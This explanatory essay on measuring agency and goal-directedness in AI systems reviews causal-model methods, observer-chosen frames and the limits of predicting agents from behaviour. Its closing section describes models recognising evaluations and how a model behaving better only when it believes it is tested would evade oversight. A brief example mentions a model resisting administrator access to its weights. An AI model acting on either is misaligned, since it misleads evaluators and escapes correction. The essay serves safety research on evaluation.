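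Richens and Everitt tested the method in simulation on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one decision between two options and two hidden variables. In theory, the method recovers the model exactly if the agent always chooses the best action. For nearly optimal agents, the error grows in proportion to how far they fall short of optimal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the result to contrast such agents with a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. But Richens and Everitt assume that we already know which variable is the decision and what the agent wants. Their theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment on the way to its goal, so it doesn't cover the icy floor.

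Other researchers have tried to find agents without intervening. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, trained an agent to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid and used it as a template for what agents are like. A system built on this template then watched a different agent, which was heading for the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. The system learned to imitate the agent and performed almost as well as it did. A randomly moving decoy is easy to tell from an agent, though, and they didn't try one that moves steadily in one direction without a goal, as a rolling marble does.

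Gunnar Zarncke's *unsupervised agent discovery* searches unlabelled data for groups of variables that interact with everything else only through their inputs and outputs. It classed several solar panels as a single agent because they responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke notes that people check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades them. He calls such experiments promising but beyond the scope of his work.

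## What the observer decides before measuring

Before running any of these tests, the observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables to record, how long to watch and what to compare the result with. These decisions are easy to overlook when the system is a mouse, because most people would make them the same way. People would disagree about them for an AI system, and their choices can change the verdict.

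### One booking assistant, three boundaries

Suppose a language model with fixed weights books a user's train ticket every morning on a website with two buttons, "Book" and "Cancel". It can press a button only once a day. One night, a fault swaps what the buttons do. To apply Kenton and colleagues' definition, we ask whether the system changes its behaviour now that its actions have different effects.

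| What we count as the system | The next 20 mornings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, starting afresh each day | Presses "Book" every time and gets no tickets | Doesn't adapt |
| The model and a file of notes it can write | Fails once, notes the fault, then presses "Cancel" 19 times | Adapts |
| The model without notes, and its user | Fails once, the user rewrites the instructions, then it presses "Cancel" 19 times | Adapts |

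The weights are the same in all three rows. The test is easiest to pass with the widest boundary, but we then learn little about the model from the result, just as we learn little about a hammer by finding that a carpenter with a hammer is an agent. The observer should choose the boundary according to the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know what the assistant will do while its user is on holiday has to leave the user outside the boundary.

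The choice of variables can matter just as much. Suppose the buttons work properly, but the website puts them in a random order each day, and the assistant always presses "Book". Over 20 mornings, the assistant has 20 bits of trajectory constraint if we record the button's label, but 0 bits if we record whether it pressed the left or the right button. The timescale matters because, on the first morning after the fault, the assistant with notes looks exactly like the one without. The baseline matters because getting a ticket counts as 1 bit of optimisation power compared with pressing a button at random, but 0 bits compared with an older model that always succeeds. Some measures require further choices, such as where to draw the line between likely and unlikely trajectories, or which variables a goal can refer to in MEG.

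### Four properties and a frame for each

Abel and colleagues argue that no system's agency can be measured without choices by the observer, which they call a *reference frame*. Their definition of agency, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), has four conditions. An agent must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in light of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

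Abel and colleagues illustrate separateness with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The same problem arises in a learning program that uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could count the whole network and the program's random number generator as the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that this choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

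The second condition is meant to separate a bird flapping its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. To find the source of an action, we need a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on which variables that model includes. If a model of the demolition site left out the crane operator, for example, the ball might look like the source.

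For the third condition, Abel and colleagues point out that we could even give a rock the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. To rule this out, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict something. The fourth condition depends on which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation. The assistant that always presses "Book" is adapting if we count any change in its movements, but following a fixed rule if we count only changes in how it responds to the same page.

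Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't proved it formally. It supports the claim that we always have to choose a frame, which seems right. It gives less support to the stronger claim that a different choice would change the verdict. For the source of an action, they claim only that this happens in some cases. In others the choice makes no difference. For instance, we have to name a goal before we can calculate a random walker's MEG, but the score is zero whichever goal we name.

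They also call these choices arbitrary, which goes too far. They themselves suggest we could choose frames by how well each predicts or explains behaviour, as Dennett's intentional stance does. If some frames predict better than others, we have a reason to prefer them.

### Which cheese, and whose goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their cases of a mouse with no cheese and a mouse beside a black hole don't establish this, but they have broader arguments.

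One choice the observer makes is how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player might want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or just something yellow. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the system's past behaviour will often fit both the original goal and the more specific one.

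Experiments can separate any two of these goals. If we put yellow wax at one end of the corridor and white cheese at the other, we can learn from the mouse's choice whether it was after the colour. Ten yes-or-no details give 1,024 possible goals, but ten well-chosen experiments could be enough to tell them apart. We only have to settle the details that matter for our purpose, even though, as Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say, the list of details never ends. They mention a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. An evaluator would need to know whether the model would do the same on another server, but could leave many finer details open.

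A second argument concerns systems that respond to each other, such as Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice, each trying to guess what the other will do. If the mice are competing and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and anyone measuring its goals has to work out which. An analyst who left the other mouse out of the model would count a bluff as evidence that the first mouse didn't want cheese. Including both mice means assuming either that they cooperate or that they compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

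Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because networks can achieve the same goal in many ways. But they acknowledge that the program may have been bad at this kind of problem. In networks with hidden units, reordering those units doesn't change what the network does, and this alone makes lists of weights hard to compare. Running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned, so this experiment is a better argument against reading raw weights than against measuring behaviour.

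One proposal is to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, where researchers could look for features such as persistence without attributing mental states. This could be useful, but the researchers would still have to decide what to put in the simulation and what counts as persistence.

### Relative but still testable

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still belong to the system being measured. A passenger walking forward through a train might be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts about the passenger, and anyone with the right instruments can check them. Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, but the example of speed shows that this doesn't follow.

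The same is true of the booking assistant. The claim that the model and its notes file adapt to swapped buttons within 20 mornings could have proved false, and a sceptic could repeat the experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. So their disagreement with the people who design these measures is partly about the word "objective".

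We can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding 100, but we have no formula for converting a score for the model alone into a score for the model with its notes. Until someone provides one, we can only compare two systems measured in the same frame. Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of a frame to future work.

We should also choose the frame before seeing the results. Three boundaries, two ways of recording a button press, two lengths of time and two baselines make 24 frames for the booking assistant. A developer who wanted to show that it wasn't an agent could try them all and publish only the one that best supported that claim.

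### How a system processes information

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour alone is the wrong evidence for agency. Results can hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards, or suggest one that isn't there. If we define an agent as something that behaves like one, anything that imitates an agent counts as an agent. They instead propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system turns its input *I* into its output *R*.

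A Class I system only scales or shifts its input and adds some noise. A Class II system changes the input in a way that nobody can fully reverse, and may have a memory, but always applies the same transformation 𝒯. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes in response to the system's own output:

$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t)$$

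Here ε is noise and 𝒢 is the rule that updates the transformation. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Three simulated devices illustrate the classes. The Class I device is a thermostatic switch. The Class II device is a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. The Class III device is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity. Given the same input pattern repeatedly, the plain memristor settled into a repeating response, while the adaptive one's response kept drifting. The adaptive memristor meets the condition although it learns nothing and has no goal, so the condition is at most necessary, not sufficient.

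The thermostat fits the scheme badly. The simulated switch turns on and off on a fixed cycle regardless of its input, so it resembles a lamp on a timer more than a thermostat. A real thermostat's output is only "on" or "off", which isn't enough to recover the temperature, so it doesn't meet the definition of Class I. Yet Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II.

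One of their tests for adaptation could also give false positives. They sweep the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz and measure how strongly the output follows it. For the adaptive memristor, this response rises during the sweep. But it would also rise for a simple filter that blocks low frequencies and never adapts. With a cutoff of 1 hertz, such a filter would pass about 10% of the signal's amplitude at the start and over 99% at the end. Repeating the same input is a better test.

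More fundamentally, the line between Class II and Class III depends on the observer. The model alone, with its fixed weights, is at most Class II. If we count the notes file as part of the system's rule, the rule changes whenever the assistant writes to the file, so the system is Class III. But we could also treat the notes as a memory that an unchanging model reads each morning, which makes the system Class II. The adaptive memristor has the same ambiguity, since fixed equations determine how its sensitivity changes. Kagan and colleagues object to frame-dependence, but their classification is frame-dependent in this way.

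Their tests also use only a record of inputs and outputs. An evaluator could try them on a system without looking inside it, though as tests of behaviour they can still mislead.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Even if everyone agrees on the frame, a complete record of what a system has done may not be enough to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (ICML 2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out how much such a record lets us predict. They make several assumptions that help the observer. The AI has an internal model of cause and effect, always chooses what this model predicts will work best, and is right about the effect of every option in the setting where we watch it. We also know what it wants and have seen the results of each option many times.

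Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A helps all of these patients, and B helps half. If every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure, it seems obvious that the AI will prefer A.

But the other 60% of patients have never had good blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the data equally well. In the first, A would help 80% of all patients taking the new drug and B would help 20%. In the second, A would help 40% and B would help 80%. The AI would choose A if it had the first model and B if it had the second, and nothing it has done so far reveals which one it has.

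In this simple case, their theorem says that we can rule out B only if

$$P_A(Y{=}1,z)-P_B(Y{=}1,z)>1-P_B(z),$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the treatment helps and *z* means good blood pressure. The left side is A's advantage among patients who already had good blood pressure, counted as a share of all patients, which is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The right side is the share of patients we haven't observed in that condition, which is 0.6. Those patients could all respond better to B, so A's overall advantage in the AI's model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If the treatments worked equally well among patients with good blood pressure but more than two-thirds of all patients were in that group, the inequality would hold and we could rule out B.

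The bounds widen when we drop some of the observer's advantages. If the AI has learned a goal of its own that agrees with ours at least 90% of the time when a treatment helps, the worst case for A falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two goals are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value. It also falls to −1 if we know the goal but tell the AI only that something about the patients has changed, not what. In both of these cases, we can't use the record to rule out any decision.

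These are worst cases, and they allow any internal model that fits the data, however strange. In the second model above, A helps everyone whose blood pressure is naturally good and nobody whose good blood pressure comes from the drug. Most doctors would consider that unlikely, and an AI that had learned from medical textbooks might too. The theorem shows only that predicting AI systems requires assumptions beyond the record of behaviour, so they may still be predictable in practice.

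This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's proof that an observer can recover an agent's causal model from its choices, because their observer sees how the agent chooses under many different changes to its environment. Bellot and colleagues similarly prove that watching an AI in several altered settings can tighten the bounds.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can't easily vary one difference between settings, whether the AI is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model often recognised tests and had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites the finding in OpenAI's November safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6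 Astra did. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, even when it didn't mention them, and expects that its successors will always be aware of them without a change of course.

In the theorem, let *z* now mean "this is real use", and suppose that every observation comes from a test the AI recognised as one. The share of observations with *z* is then zero, so the left side of the inequality is 0 and the right side is 1. However many tests the AI has passed, we can't rule out any decision in real use without a further assumption, such as that the AI treats tests and real use alike. That assumption may well hold, since an AI can recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

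If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, then the more tests it recognises, the safer it looks. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in ten when it thinks the task is real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in about 10 of every 1,000 tests. If a later version recognises 99%, that falls to about 1 in 1,000, although both versions misbehave on 100 of every 1,000 real tasks. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in tests, but not of how often it misbehaves on real tasks.

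OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about the earlier model. In September 2026 it added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

This is especially awkward for measures that depend on experiments. To find out whether a system adapts for the sake of results, an evaluator has to make unusual changes, such as making a tool's output random so that the choice of tool no longer matters. Such changes are rare in ordinary work, so they probably make a test easier to recognise. Records of real use avoid this problem and sometimes contain natural experiments, such as a website fault that swaps two buttons. But nobody controls those faults, so other things may have changed at the same time.
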